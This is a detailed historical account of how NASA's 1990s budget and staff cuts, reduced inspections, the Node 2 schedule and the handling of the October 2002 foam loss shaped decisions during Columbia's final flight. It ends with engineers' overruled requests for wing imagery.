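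Goldin rejected the charge that he was trading safety for savings. In 1994 he told staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, NASA's center for robotic exploration in California, that when he asked for budget cuts, people warned him about shuttle safety, and that he thought this was "a bunch of crap". He had some grounds for this, since that year's reviews had found no harm and managers defending a budget have an obvious reason to bring up safety. But an Administrator who dismisses such warnings in public makes it harder for staff to raise a real one. The remark is good evidence of what NASA's leader thought of safety as an argument against cuts, but weaker evidence about engineers with a technical worry, who may not have heard it or thought it applied to them.

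### NASA stops cutting

By early 1995 the shuttle was expected to cost $2.5 billion more over the next five years than its likely budget, and the cuts continued for most of the decade. NASA as a whole lost a quarter of its workforce in the 1990s through early retirement, buyouts, and not replacing others who left. It froze hiring for most of the period. These methods avoided layoffs but gave NASA limited control over which skills it lost.

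Roy Bridges, a later director of Kennedy, thought the cuts had gone too deep, and his position gave him leverage that most engineers lacked. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, he threatened to resign unless NASA reversed the reductions in his civil service staff, particularly in safety.

NASA dropped its plans for further downsizing in December 1999, according to *Major Management Challenges and Program Risks*, GAO's testimony to the Board (Li 2003). In material he gave the Senate in March 2000, Goldin acknowledged that five years of buyouts and downsizing had produced "serious skill imbalances and an overtaxed core workforce". He also acknowledged that workload and stress had increased for the remaining employees, which raised the potential for harm to operations and safety. NASA announced that it would stop cutting before it reached its target of 17,500 employees across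 the agency, and that the human space flight centers would immediately hire several hundred people.

This was a significant admission, because NASA's leader had dismissed safety objections six years earlier. In January 2001, GAO went further and reported that staff losses had reduced NASA's ability to support the shuttle safely. It found too few qualified people in many key areas and signs of fatigue among the remaining staff. Li told the Board in June 2003 that shortages persisted in fields such as flight software and electrical engineering, and that staff were still giving up leave and missing training courses. But according to Foust's *Watching the CAIB at work*, Li said under questioning that the workforce had not shrunk so much that flying was unsafe.

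The new hiring stopped the decline in the shuttle's civil service staff without reversing it. The program had 1,777 civil servants in 1999, 1,786 in 2000 and 1,718 in 2002.

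## 1995 to 2002: safety checks are cut and warnings are overruled

In 1996 and 1997 NASA cut nearly 6,000 shuttle jobs and changed how it checked the work of the people who remained. The case for checking less came mainly from a committee of six led by Christopher Kraft, a former director of Johnson Space Center. Goldin had asked Kraft in November 1994 for ways to run the shuttle much more cheaply. The committee's findings, NASA's *Report of the Space Shuttle Management Independent Review Team* (1995), became known as the Kraft Report.

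### "Mature and reliable"

Kraft's team thought NASA was still running the shuttle like an experiment. Technicians replaced about 150 pieces of hardware each time they prepared an orbiter, although an average flight produced only ten anomalies, most of them trivial. After more than 65 successful launches, the team considered the shuttle "mature and reliable" and "about as safe as today's technology will provide". It advised NASA to freeze the design, test less between flights and hand daily operations to a single company.

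The team also wanted NASA to shrink safety and quality assurance "without reducing safety". Recent studies had estimated that as many as 4,000 people did this work, at a cost of more than $350 million. The team believed that NASA had built a "safety shield" after Challenger. It said managers avoided decisions that involved risk because they feared the consequences for themselves, and people cited safety to block change. It thought the layers of checks might even make the shuttle less safe, because they left no individual feeling responsible.

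The point about responsibility has some merit, and the National Research Council's 1988 committee had made a similar one. But that committee also wanted people outside the Shuttle Program to approve hardware and software, while Kraft's team wanted less outside checking. The team also didn't identify which checks NASA could do without. It left that to NASA and the new contractor, which would get a share of the savings as an incentive.

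Everyone on the team knew spaceflight or the aerospace business well, but four of the six had held senior jobs at companies that worked on the shuttle or for NASA. One was a vice president of General Research, the consultancy that had called the early cuts a healthy "tightening up". The team suggested that NASA save time by picking its prime contractor from its existing contractors, without an open competition.

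The fleet had already lost Challenger, and its successful flights were weak evidence that the shuttle was mature. In 1989 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had estimated the shuttle's reliability at between 97 and 99 percent. At 98 percent, or an average of one loss in fifty flights, a fleet has about a 27 percent chance of flying 65 times without a loss (0.98^65).

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo fire, replied in May 1995. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the Panel wrote that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps", and that NASA might never be able to freeze the design completely. Kraft's team had also predicted that people used to the old methods would use safety as a shield to resist its proposals, which gave NASA a reason to discount objections before anyone had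 made them. The Panel called it "extremely callous" to accuse people with honest reservations of conspiracy when one more accident would end the program.

NASA accepted the Kraft Report's advice anyway. It halted some planned upgrades, but reversed that decision a year later. In August 1995, it invited companies to compete for the prime contract.

### One contractor for daily operations

The Shuttle Program was then managing 86 contracts with 56 firms. Lockheed Martin and Rockwell, its two major operations contractors, formed United Space Alliance to seek the combined work. NASA chose the new company for the contract in November 1995 without considering any others, and they signed it on 1 October 1996. United Space Alliance took over much of the work of preparing the orbiters and boosters, along with inspections that NASA employees had done.

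Under NASA's older contracts, the agency paid a company's costs plus a profit, so a company that cut its costs also reduced the base used to calculate its future fees. NASA designed the new contract to fix this by letting United Space Alliance keep 35 percent of any savings, while NASA took the other 65 percent.

NASA set "gates", safety requirements that the company had to meet before it could earn any performance fee. The fee also depended partly on launching on time. Gates like these work best when a safety problem shows up soon enough to cost the company money, so they are probably weaker against slow decline. A company that drops an inspection saves money that year, but a flaw the inspector would have caught may stay in the vehicle for years before it does any harm.

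The contract also moved NASA's staff from oversight, in which they checked the contractor's work themselves, to insight, in which they reviewed its reports and measurements. Measurements from thousands of jobs can reveal a trend that no single inspector would see, but insight depends on the contractor recording its problems. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that experienced NASA engineers changed jobs during the transition and that less experienced ones took over positions monitoring the contract. NASA came to rely on United Space Alliance and its subcontractors to identify, track and resolve problems.

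The early reviews were good. In November 1996 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which had attacked the Kraft Report 18 months before, concluded that streamlining had not created "unacceptable flight or ground risks". Its review covered seven topics, including whether NASA would maintain independent safety oversight. The Board later found no evidence that combining the contracts had by itself made the shuttle technically riskier, though it thought the transfer of responsibilities had created barriers to communication.

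In 1996 supporters of the contract forecast that it would save $500 million to $1 billion a year by the early 2000s, but by one estimate it saved only a little over $1 billion in its first six years. One reason for the shortfall was that Marshall and its contractors, with the Shuttle Program's agreement, kept the engines, boosters and external tank out of the contract. It therefore never covered building Columbia's tank or applying the tank's foam.

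### Fewer inspections

Kennedy cut its mandatory government inspection points by more than 80 percent after the operations contract began, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003). The Board did not give totals for Kennedy, but it did for Marshall, where government inspection points fell from 49,000 in 1990 to 13,700 in 2002 (72 percent). Inspections by Marshall's contractors fell from 821,000 to 461,000 (44 percent) over the same period, so the ratio of government to contractor inspections went from about 1 in 17 to 1 in 34. Some of Marshall's decline may have come before the Kraft Report, and the operations contract can't explain much of it, because Marshall's main contracts stayed outside that contract.

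NASA mostly removed inspection points where another inspection or test already covered the same work. Inspectors still looked at nearly every task involving the most critical hardware. The value of the lost second checks depends on whether two inspectors miss the same flaws. If each misses one flaw in 20 and their mistakes are unrelated, only one flaw in 400 gets past both, and removing one inspector lets through 20 times as many. The second inspector adds much less if both tend to miss the same hidden flaws.

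By 2003 nearly everyone the Board interviewed at Kennedy thought the inspections were inadequate and hard to expand. Some parts stamped "ground test only" had flown on the shuttle before anyone noticed. About two years before Columbia's last launch, staff asked for a final government review of each main engine before it went to the orbiter for installation. Managers repeatedly refused because they had too few people, so NASA's quality staff did an informal review instead.

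The engine request was unrelated to the foam, but it is a clear case of staff raising a concern that NASA lacked the resources to act on. The staff kept asking and did what they could without approval.

The Board also found that NASA and its contractors took workplace hazards very seriously. United Space Alliance gave employees "Time Out" cards and encouraged them to stop any job they thought was dangerous, and NASA had a form for reporting concerns anonymously to headquarters. These measures supported workers who saw a hazard on the shop floor, but they did not supply the inspectors needed for additional engine inspections.

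### Three people who objected

José Garcia, a NASA manager with 30 years at Kennedy, wrote President Clinton a three-page letter dated 25 August 1995, according to Aviation Week's *NASA engineer tells Clinton reorganization imperils Shuttle*. At Kennedy, a government engineering team and a contractor team checked each other's work. Garcia wrote that NASA was dismantling this system to save money, and called the change the biggest threat to the crew's safety since Challenger. He granted that two teams were expensive but thought they were the main reason the shuttle had done better than other launch vehicles.

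Garcia wrote to Clinton that before Goldin's time he had always felt he could take a concern to management. He added that anyone without "a hidden agenda or fear of losing his job" would admit that the cuts affected safety. His comments show that one experienced manager thought at the time that NASA had stopped listening and that colleagues might be too worried about their jobs to agree with him.

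Wayne Littles, at NASA headquarters, answered Garcia in October. Garcia replied on NASA letterhead in January 1996 that he and hundreds of colleagues in Kennedy's engineering organization had read the answer and disagreed with many of its points. He still had his job five months after writing to the president, but he had not changed the plan, and NASA had already chosen United Space Alliance.

Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle from headquarters, was open to cuts, and in February 1995 he had briefed Goldin on the workforce review that found room to remove another 5,900 people. But he objected to moving the Shuttle Program's management from headquarters to Johnson, because this would bring back the structure that NASA had abandoned after Challenger. "It is a safety issue," he said. Goldin let him argue the point several times and then went ahead with the move. O'Connor resigned in early 1996.

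The Los Angeles Times article *Ex-Shuttle Chief Sees Flight Safety Put in Jeopardy* reported that a senior aide on the House Science Committee dismissed the idea that O'Connor was protecting his turf. It also quoted an observer who said that at least two other senior NASA managers had quietly quit in the previous few years, reportedly over safety, but this claim adds little because it is secondhand and gives no names.

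Goldin had a reasonable case. Kraft's team had found that under headquarters management, the centers' leaders had trouble getting technical advice to the people running the program. O'Connor's argument that the headquarters arrangement had worked "for 10 years without a mishap" also had the same weakness as Kraft's argument from 65 successful launches. But later events favored O'Connor. The Board found that putting Johnson in charge had revived some of the rivalries and communication problems between centers. In 2002 O'Keefe moved the program's management back to headquarters, and O'Connor returned to NASA as its safety chief.

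Roy Bridges, the Kennedy director who threatened to resign over cuts to his civil service staff, seems to have had more success. He told the Board about the threat in testimony in March 2003. The number of civil servants working on the shuttle at Kennedy fell from 788 in 1997 to 613 in 1999, and then hardly changed. But NASA dropped its downsizing plans across the agency in December 1999, so it is hard to tell how much Bridges achieved.

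All three objected openly and reached very senior people, so NASA's leaders knew about these concerns. Engineers who saw what happened might have concluded that a warning got results only when it came from the head of a space center, but that is a guess.

### The independent review of 1999

Five seconds after Columbia lifted off in July 1999, a short circuit cut power to two of the six computers that controlled its main engines, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Maintenance, Material, and Management Inputs* (2003). On the same flight, a pin came loose inside an engine and ruptured the nozzle. Joseph Rothenberg, NASA's head of space flight, asked Henry McDonald, the director of a NASA center, to lead an independent team. Rothenberg explained in *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team Report to the Associate Administrator* that he wanted to compare shuttle maintenance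 with the best practices in aviation.

McDonald's team worked from October to December and published its findings the following March in NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000). The team suspected that the wire that failed on the July flight had been damaged four or five years earlier, before United Space Alliance had its contract. Before that flight, pins had come out of engines 19 times without rupturing a nozzle, and the team thought this had led NASA to accept the risk.

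When NASA checked the fleet's wiring in 1999, it was so short of skilled people that it assigned critical inspections to quality staff with no wiring experience. Inspectors then examined Columbia's wiring in much more detail during an overhaul that ended in February 2001 and found 4,884 anomalies.

McDonald's team disagreed with Kraft's on almost everything. Kraft's team had wanted NASA to rely more on the shuttle's backup systems, so that it could test less and launch with minor faults. McDonald's team found 76 places in the orbiter where damage to the wiring could disable a system and its backup together. At six of those places, the damage could have shut down all three main engines. The team also rejected the idea that after a hundred flights the shuttle was operational in the way an airliner is.

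The team had "a major concern" that NASA was letting critical safety processes erode, and thought the main factor these problems shared was cuts in money and suitable staff. Some technical areas had only one expert. The team criticized the move from oversight to insight and the loss of inspection points. It wanted NASA to hire its own people instead of more contractors, and to make its safety organization an independent overseer again rather than just a "safety auditor".

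The team acknowledged that NASA had clearly told its staff never to let cost or schedule compromise safety. But it wrote that the workforce had "received a conflicting message" because NASA also emphasized cutting costs and staff and was under pressure to fly more often for the space station. Three years before the accident, then, outside reviewers had concluded that the cuts had affected what staff thought NASA wanted.

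The team's measurements are less direct. At Marshall, physical strain among the staff was well above the national norm, although the usual sources of job stress were near normal. The team took this as a sign of chronic instability at work. Small focus groups at Kennedy had unfavorable views of communication and other aspects of their work. These results show strain among workers, but not a belief that NASA would ignore a safety concern. On whether workers' concerns reached the Shuttle Program, the team wrote only that communication "appeared to leave room for improvement". The Board later used the phrase about conflicting messages in its own analysis, so the two reports should not count as separate evidence.

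NASA responded quickly to the urgent findings. The team had set four requirements for the next flight, 37 more for the following four flights and 30 for January 2001, according to Government Executive's *Midcourse Correction* (2000). Rothenberg, in *Statement of Mr. Joseph H. Rothenberg*, listed another ten with a deadline of 2005 and promised a plan to address them all. NASA pointed out that the team had endorsed further flights once it had dealt with the immediate items. But the Board found that the communication problems the team had described remained in 2003, and that the safety organization was still not independent.

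### The safety organization in 2003

The head of Johnson's shuttle safety division held four roles across the center, the Shuttle Program and headquarters, including manager for safety, reliability and quality assurance in the Shuttle Program. Before each launch, he had to review work that was partly his own. In March 2001, NASA's Inspector General warned that his responsibilities were nearly identical to those of another official who reported to a different manager.

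The Shuttle Program's manager had a safety staff of one, and nobody in the program was responsible for assessing risks across the whole vehicle. United Space Alliance had delegated hazard analysis to Boeing. By 2001, the Shuttle Program no longer required Boeing to examine how the parts of the shuttle could endanger each other, and Boeing analyzed only the individual subsystems.

This change to NASA's checks is the most relevant to the accident, since the danger came from one part of the shuttle hitting another. A fuller analysis might not have helped, though, because NASA already had a hazard report on debris strikes and the Board thought it was useless for making decisions.

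In 2002 a 14-member task force, supported by the research organization RAND, told NASA that the agency had no truly independent safety office with the power to stop a critical part of a mission. It proposed that NASA, the operating contractor and an independent safety office each hold a "key" to every launch, so that any one of them could stop it by refusing to sign. The Board didn't think this was a perfect solution, but it agreed that the shuttle needed an independent group with the authority to halt preparations for a flight.

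### Upgrades and repairs

Goldin had dismissed warnings about shuttle safety in 1994, but in June 1999 he told the White House that the country faced a "Space Launch Crisis". He wrote that the budget for 2000 could not pay for upgrades that would make the shuttle significantly safer. In March 2000 NASA presented Congress with a list of upgrades to finish by 2008, including electric power units, better tires, a modern cockpit and a system for monitoring the main engines.

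In its budget request for 2002, NASA outlined five years of shuttle upgrades costing $1.836 billion, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. In the next request, NASA cut the plan by 34 percent, to $1.220 billion. The shuttle's operating costs had risen but its total budget was fixed, so NASA used the upgrade money for operations, obsolete parts and buildings. It eventually rejected or deferred nearly all of the safety upgrades. The Board said that approving an upgrade for safety and then canceling it to save money made the idea of mission safety "rather hollow".

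NASA's annual budget for upgrades rose from $175 million in 1999 to $380 million in 2002, then fell to $348 million in 2003. Even with the increase, NASA planned to spend much less than it had said safety required. The lost upgrades probably did not cause the accident, since nothing on NASA's list would have kept foam on the tank or strengthened the front edge of the wing.

Advisory bodies and senators repeatedly warned about the shuttle's funding. In March 2001 one of NASA's advisory committees recommended roughly tripling the upgrade budget. That September the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (2001) told senators that planned spending did not match the risks of flying an aging shuttle until 2020 or beyond. In its annual report for 2001, quoted by SpaceRef, the panel concluded that the budgets were too small to "improve or even maintain" the shuttle's level of safety. Five senators called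 the administration's budget strategy "dangerously inadequate".

Part of the problem was that nobody knew how long the shuttle would fly. Between 1986 and 2002, NASA's target date for replacing it moved from 2002 to 2006, then to 2012 and finally to 2020 or later. An upgrade that takes until 2008 is worth paying for if the shuttle flies until 2020, but not if it retires in 2006. Each decision to postpone an upgrade may have been sensible given the retirement date at the time, but the shuttle kept flying without the upgrades.

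The same uncertainty affected NASA's buildings. In 2000 the agency identified 100 repairs it considered urgent, and an advisory committee that toured Kennedy found several facilities "in deplorable condition". In the building where workers assembled the shuttle, NASA had put up nets and a second roof to stop concrete from falling on the vehicle. NASA asked the White House for $600 million for repairs in the 2002 budget and got nothing, though Congress added $25 million for the assembly building.

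Neglect of the launch pads damaged the shuttles' wings. Rain washed zinc from exposed primer on the pads onto the wings' front edges, where it caused pinholes in the carbon panels. Foam later broke a panel of this kind on Columbia, and the Board attributed the breach to the foam, not to pinholes.

In November 2002 NASA decided to keep flying the shuttle until at least 2010 and moved money to it from the program to develop new launch technology. It also planned a new program of safety improvements and repairs to extend the shuttle's life, and requested $281.4 million to start it in fiscal year 2004, which began eight months after Columbia's last flight.

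## 2001 to February 2003: a fixed launch date and the last flight

From 2001 the shuttle's launch schedule depended increasingly on the space station, which had already cost the shuttle program money. When George W. Bush became president that January, the station was $4 billion over its projected budget. His administration limited it to a smaller design, called US Core Complete, with room for a crew of three. The last American piece would be Node 2, a module supplied by Italy, to which Europe and Japan would attach their laboratories.

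Sean O'Keefe, then deputy director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, presented the plan to Congress in May 2001. It cut the flights needed to reach Core Complete from 36 to 30 and canceled unfinished parts worth about $1 billion, including living quarters and an escape craft. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, O'Keefe warned that NASA's credibility with the administration and Congress would "hang in the balance" while it tried to control the station's costs.

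At the budget office's request, NASA set up a task force that July to work out how to do this. In November the task force recommended limiting the shuttle to four flights a year, and its chair, Thomas Young, proposed what became known as the "performance gate", which would give NASA two years to show that it could manage the station. In the fall of 2003 the government would review the results and either consider a bigger station or stop at Core Complete. The same day, O'Keefe told Congress that the administration would adopt the idea and that NASA needed new leaders. A week later Bush nominated him to run the agency, where he would carry out a plan he had proposed.

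The Shuttle Program calculated that with four flights a year it could launch Node 2 by 19 February 2004. By all accounts the date was realistic at first, and managers assumed they could postpone it if they had to. But NASA's new leaders came to see an on-time launch as proof that their approach worked, and the Board wrote that these leaders "brushed aside" suggestions that meeting the date would be difficult. The task force had asked for a credible program but not for this date, and in its 2002 follow-up review it warned of "significant risk" in the Node 2 schedule.

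### Ten flights in 16 months

Before the station, NASA could postpone a troubled mission and fly another in the meantime. Station parts had to go up in a fixed order, so a delay to one flight pushed back the flights after it. In the summer of 2002 technical problems grounded the whole fleet, and Discovery was out of service for 17 more months of major maintenance. In August managers decided to modify Columbia after its science mission so it could help with station flights from the following autumn. Columbia's return to Earth and the preparation for its next launch were now part of the Node 2 schedule.

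By then NASA had to launch ten flights in less than 16 months. Four of them were scheduled for the last five months, a rate of nearly ten a year. The Rogers Commission had criticized NASA for its nine flights in 1985, when it had four orbiters available and no station to assemble.

Each month the shuttle and station managers briefed O'Keefe on their schedule margin, the spare days between the time the remaining work needed and the time left before the deadline. The margin for Node 2 typically took up more than half of the slides, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Managers found extra days in several ways:

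- They had workers at Kennedy prepare orbiters through the winter holidays of 2002, and expected to do the same in 2003.
- They arranged for a third daily shift from March 2003, which would gain eight days for each of two flights.
- They reduced the shuttle's structural inspection requirements and the testing of station hardware at Kennedy, and had workers do more tasks at once.
- They planned to move Columbia in and out of its hangar several times to make room for other orbiters, often without a spare day between moves.

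Seven of the flight controllers on Columbia's last flight lacked current certifications. NASA had scheduled five of them for the next mission, which would have left them little time to recertify.

Headquarters also sent managers a screen saver that counted down to 19 February 2004. Employees found it amusing because they thought NASA would miss the date, but they also took it as a sign of what headquarters cared about.

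Their managers did not expect to make the date either. In a December 2002 slide, they told Administrator O'Keefe that the shuttle could be up to 45 days late and that Node 2 would most likely launch between 19 March and 19 April, but they kept 19 February as the target. The Board wrote that nobody at NASA wanted to be the one to stand up and say "We can't make that date", but the managers came close to saying so in this slide. The staff still went on giving up tests and holidays for a date that their own managers thought unlikely.

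After the accident, several senior managers told the Board that there had been no undue pressure to meet the date. But people who worked on the shuttle and station described a great deal of pressure, and some raised it with investigators unprompted. One was not convinced that people had enough time "to work the problems correctly". Another thought the schedule probably affected decisions subconsciously, even though nobody wanted it to.

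The Board decided that "the weight of evidence supports the workforce view". It was probably right, because the slides and the screen saver date from before the accident and support the staff's account. Interviews given after a fatal accident are weak evidence on either side, since managers had reason to deny rushing and everyone else had reason to look back for signs of it. The Board was more cautious about whether the pressure changed any decision about safety. It found only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" managers, including in their handling of a foam loss in October 2002.

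### The foam loss of October 2002

NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the orbiter, but foam came off on most flights. On Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the heat-resistant tiles, and NASA had to replace more than 300. As orbiters kept landing safely, engineers and managers came to treat foam damage as something to repair between flights.

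Safety staff had objected at least once after a shuttle's wing was damaged. In March 1992, something gouged a carbon panel on the front edge of Atlantis's right wing. NASA concluded that orbital debris had most likely hit the panel and closed the case. The safety office still had concerns two days before the next launch, but managers cleared the flight. Laboratory tests later found bits of steel, aluminum and titanium in the panel, so foam was probably not the cause.

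On 7 October 2002, a piece of foam about 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off the left bipod ramp of the tank 33 seconds after Atlantis lifted off. It hit one of the boosters and left a gouge three inches deep. The same part of the tank would shed foam on Columbia's last flight. The group that studied launch photographs recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, NASA's label for a problem that it had to resolve, or show to be harmless, before the next launch. NASA had given this label to every earlier bipod foam loss it knew about.

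Ron Dittemore, the Shuttle Program manager, chaired the meeting that rejected the recommendation. Linda Ham, who would run the management team for Columbia's last flight, also attended. Instead of applying the label, the program's managers assigned the external tank's managers an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix. The action was due on 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's planned landing, so NASA would fly twice before the answer was due.

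Classifying the October foam loss as an anomaly would have put the foam on the agenda at Flight Readiness Reviews. The documents for Columbia's review do not discuss the loss, because program rules did not require this for a problem assigned only as an action. The classification still might not have stopped either flight. In 1992 NASA had launched a shuttle with a foam anomaly unresolved, and after heavy foam loss in 1997 it left the anomaly open for nine flights while it tried out fixes.

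Managers had a scheduling reason to avoid a delay. If the November flight had slipped past early December, the crew on the station would have exceeded its 180-day limit, and NASA would have missed the Node 2 date. The Board wrote that the Node 2 schedule "appears to have influenced" the decision, but it inferred this from the timing. If managers had already stopped thinking of foam as dangerous, they might have made the same choice even with months to spare in the schedule.

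At the Flight Readiness Review for the November flight, on 31 October, the tank project's manager, Jerry Smelser, presented the case for flying:

- Foam had not caused "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights.
- The design of the ramp had not changed since early 1993, and there had been no changes to the process or equipment over the last 60 tanks.
- Workers with more than 20 years' experience had applied the foam.
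- The chance of losing foam was no higher or lower than before.

The second point was wrong because NASA had changed the ramp's design. Foam had come off Atlantis's tank three weeks earlier despite the workers' experience. As the Board pointed out, Smelser could have said just as accurately in his last point that the chance of losing foam was as high as ever.

The headquarters safety office supported the case by estimating a 99 percent chance that foam would not come off the same area. It based this on the last 61 flights, which left out three earlier losses that NASA knew about. It also counted the right-hand ramp, which no one had seen lose foam, as equally likely to fail. The Board did not show the office's arithmetic, but one loss from 122 ramps is 0.8 percent, which would explain the figure.

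The office had also assumed that flights without usable pictures had lost no foam. Cameras had captured the left ramp clearly enough on about 71 flights before Columbia's last, and NASA knew of four losses on those flights, a rate of nearly 6 percent. After the accident, investigators found two more losses in old pictures. Columbia's own loss brought the total to seven in 72, or about 10 percent. The Board called the estimate a "sleight-of-hand effort" to make the risk look small, which implies intent, but a careless analyst could have made the same mistakes. Either way, the office was supposed to challenge the Shuttle Program's reasoning and had instead given it a misleading number.

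The safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, challenged the reasoning. In an email the following January, Paul Shack, an engineering manager at Johnson, recalled that the tank's managers had been "severely wire brushed" for writing that foam had never been a safety issue, and that O'Connor had asked for a hazard assessment. At the meeting, NASA changed the foam's status from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk". NASA defined an accepted risk as one that it understood and thought unlikely to recur. Foam loss did not fit that definition, because it kept happening and NASA did not know why. Despite the new status, the next two tanks flew with the same foam.

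Ham reread the presentation during Columbia's flight and wrote to Dittemore that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". Both had been at the meeting, and neither had questioned the rationale there. After the accident, several managers told investigators that accepting it had been a serious error.

### The strike and the team that analyzed it

The photo analysts who found the foam strike on Friday, 17 January, the day after launch, had no clear view of where it had hit. Poor maintenance had left one camera's lens out of focus. The Board thought that cuts to the budget and the camera teams had reduced NASA's ability to film launches, so a shortage of resources probably left engineers knowing less about the damage.

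By Friday afternoon Ralph Roe, who headed the Shuttle Program's vehicle engineering office, and Bill Reeves of United Space Alliance had agreed that analysis of the foam strike could wait until after the holiday weekend. The duty manager in the Mission Evaluation Room, which provided engineering support during flights, logged that there was "no rush on this issue". Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway. They estimated that the foam had hit the wing at about 510 miles an hour, and their estimates of its speed and size were close to what investigators later found.

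NASA and its contractors formed the Debris Assessment Team, co-led by Rodney Rocha of Johnson and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance. The team had more than 30 members, including engineers from several centers and companies and someone from safety, according to a NASA case study (2013). But NASA had not formally made it a "Tiger Team", which would have placed it under the Shuttle Program's procedures and managers. Its only instruction was to report by 24 January.

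The team's main tool was Crater, an equation that predicted how deep a hole debris would make in a tile. Engineers had tested Crater only with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The team thought the piece that hit Columbia could be 640 times as large, and the Board later put it at 400 times. The Boeing engineer who ran the calculation had used Crater only twice before and did not consult the company's more experienced analysts in California.

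Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The team discounted this because Crater had predicted more damage than actually occurred in tests with small pieces, and because it did not account for the tile's tougher bottom layer. For the carbon panels, the engineers used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It predicted a hole at any angle steeper than 15 degrees. In one scenario, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees, but the engineers reasoned that foam was lighter than ice and would not break through. Some were uncomfortable with this, but nobody analyzed the panels further.

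This is where the foam had made the hole. The formula had correctly indicated the danger, but the engineers had discounted its result for technical reasons. NASA wrote in its case study that the team should have done a simple calculation of the impact force, which would have come to thousands of pounds and shown that the panel would break. The case study took its figures from the Board's later report, but the team already had good estimates of the foam's size and speed.

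### The requests for pictures

The engineers knew how uncertain their analysis was and wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military could take from the ground or from satellites. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for pictures, which are the first three entries in this table.

| Date | Who asked or offered | Who received it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
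| 17 January | Bob Page, who led the photo analysts | Wayne Hale, a Shuttle Program manager at Kennedy | Hale asked the military to start planning on 22 January, and NASA canceled within 90 minutes |
| 21 January | Bob White of United Space Alliance, for employees on the team | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle integration at Johnson | Austin asked the military what it would take, and NASA's cancellation ended this too |
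| 21 January | Rocha, for the whole Debris Assessment Team | Paul Shack, an engineering manager | Shack wrote the next day that the orbiter's managers were not requesting outside help |
| 23 January | Barbara Conte and a colleague in mission operations | LeRoy Cain, a flight director | Cain checked with a senior colleague and called it "a dead issue" |
| 29 January | The Defense Department, which offered pictures | William Readdy, NASA's head of space flight | Readdy accepted only if it did not interfere with the mission, and nobody took any pictures |

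Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, the group of managers in charge of the flight. On the morning of 22 January, Austin told her about the calls to the military. Ham asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and all said no. She never asked the Debris Assessment Team, the group studying the strike. At 8:30 a.m. NASA's liaison officer told the military that NASA no longer needed its help.

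At the management team's meeting on 21 January, the day before she ended the request for pictures, Ham said that the strike made little difference to Columbia's mission "because there is not much we can do about it". An unnamed person's notes record the same reason for ending the request, and add that the program "didn't want to spend the resources". Ham was also concerned that turning Columbia for the pictures would interrupt the science experiments.

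After the accident she gave a different account. At a press conference described by CBS News, she said none of the engineers who wanted pictures had approached her and that she had been unable to find out who was asking. She did ask around, and nothing shows that Rocha's email reached her. But she knew Austin had contacted the military, and the reasons recorded during the flight were that pictures would be useless and take up resources. Those notes are secondhand, but they are better evidence of her thinking than her later account.

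Nobody had checked either reason. No one in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the military's pictures could be, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no sign that anyone had asked about their quality or cost. The Board also wrote that managers were convinced, "without study", that they could do nothing about serious damage. At the Board's request, NASA later examined two options, sending Atlantis to collect the crew and repairing the wing with materials on board Columbia.

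Ham was also thinking about the next launch. Atlantis was due to fly in about a month, and she would help manage preparations. If the argument for flying with foam loss no longer held, NASA would have to delay that flight under its own rules, and possibly the Node 2 launch as well. On 21 January she told the management team she was "really interested in" whether the argument had been good. Schedule pressure is easier to see here than in the October decision because a transcript from the time records what she was paying attention to.

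The next day, about an hour after the cancellation, she asked Austin and Roe by email whether foam was too light to endanger the orbiter. Austin replied that afternoon with "NO" in capital letters. He wrote that a foam strike could lead to structural failure during reentry and named the carbon panels among the most critical areas. But another engineer, Calvin Schomburg, told Roe that he expected nothing worse than a few tiles to replace. Managers regarded Schomburg as their expert on the orbiter's heat protection. He knew tiles well but was not an expert on the carbon panels.

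### Having to prove the danger

The Debris Assessment Team met again on the afternoon of 22 January. Some members had heard that there would be no pictures, and a United Space Alliance manager had told Madera that NASA would ask for them only if there was a "mandatory need". The team did not realize that the refusal was partly a response to Kennedy's earlier request and not a final decision on the team's own request.

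Nobody had defined a "mandatory need." When investigators later asked team members what the phrase meant, most shrugged. They thought the need was obvious, since they could not judge the damage without knowing where the foam had hit, but they could not cite a rule that required pictures. They could not get the pictures without first showing that Columbia was in danger, which they needed the pictures to do.

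During Columbia's last flight, engineers had to prove that the flight was unsafe, although NASA normally required them to prove that a flight was safe. Their uncertainty therefore counted as a reason to do nothing. The Rogers Commission had found the same reversal before Challenger's launch, when NASA required "a contractor to prove that it was not safe to launch".

The team considered adding a slide about the pictures to its presentation, but dropped the idea on 23 January. After the accident, members told the Board they had expected colleagues and managers to ridicule them if they contradicted the accepted view. That may be true, but emails from the first week show that people asked repeatedly without success.

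### Rocha's unsent email

Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle's heat protection, emailed a manager on Sunday, 19 January, to find out whether anyone had asked the crew to inspect the wing. He got no answer. In his request to Shack two days later, he wrote that without better pictures the team's findings could range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible", and he asked whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

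Rocha's team sent this request for pictures to his engineering managers instead of through the Mission Evaluation Room to the Mission Management Team. It chose that route largely because the managers running the flight were not taking part in its work. As a result, those managers saw the pictures as something engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed.

After Shack told him of the refusal, Rocha drafted a reply calling it "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He warned of "potentially grave hazards" and cited NASA's posters telling staff to speak up if something was not safe. He printed the draft and showed it to a colleague but never sent it.

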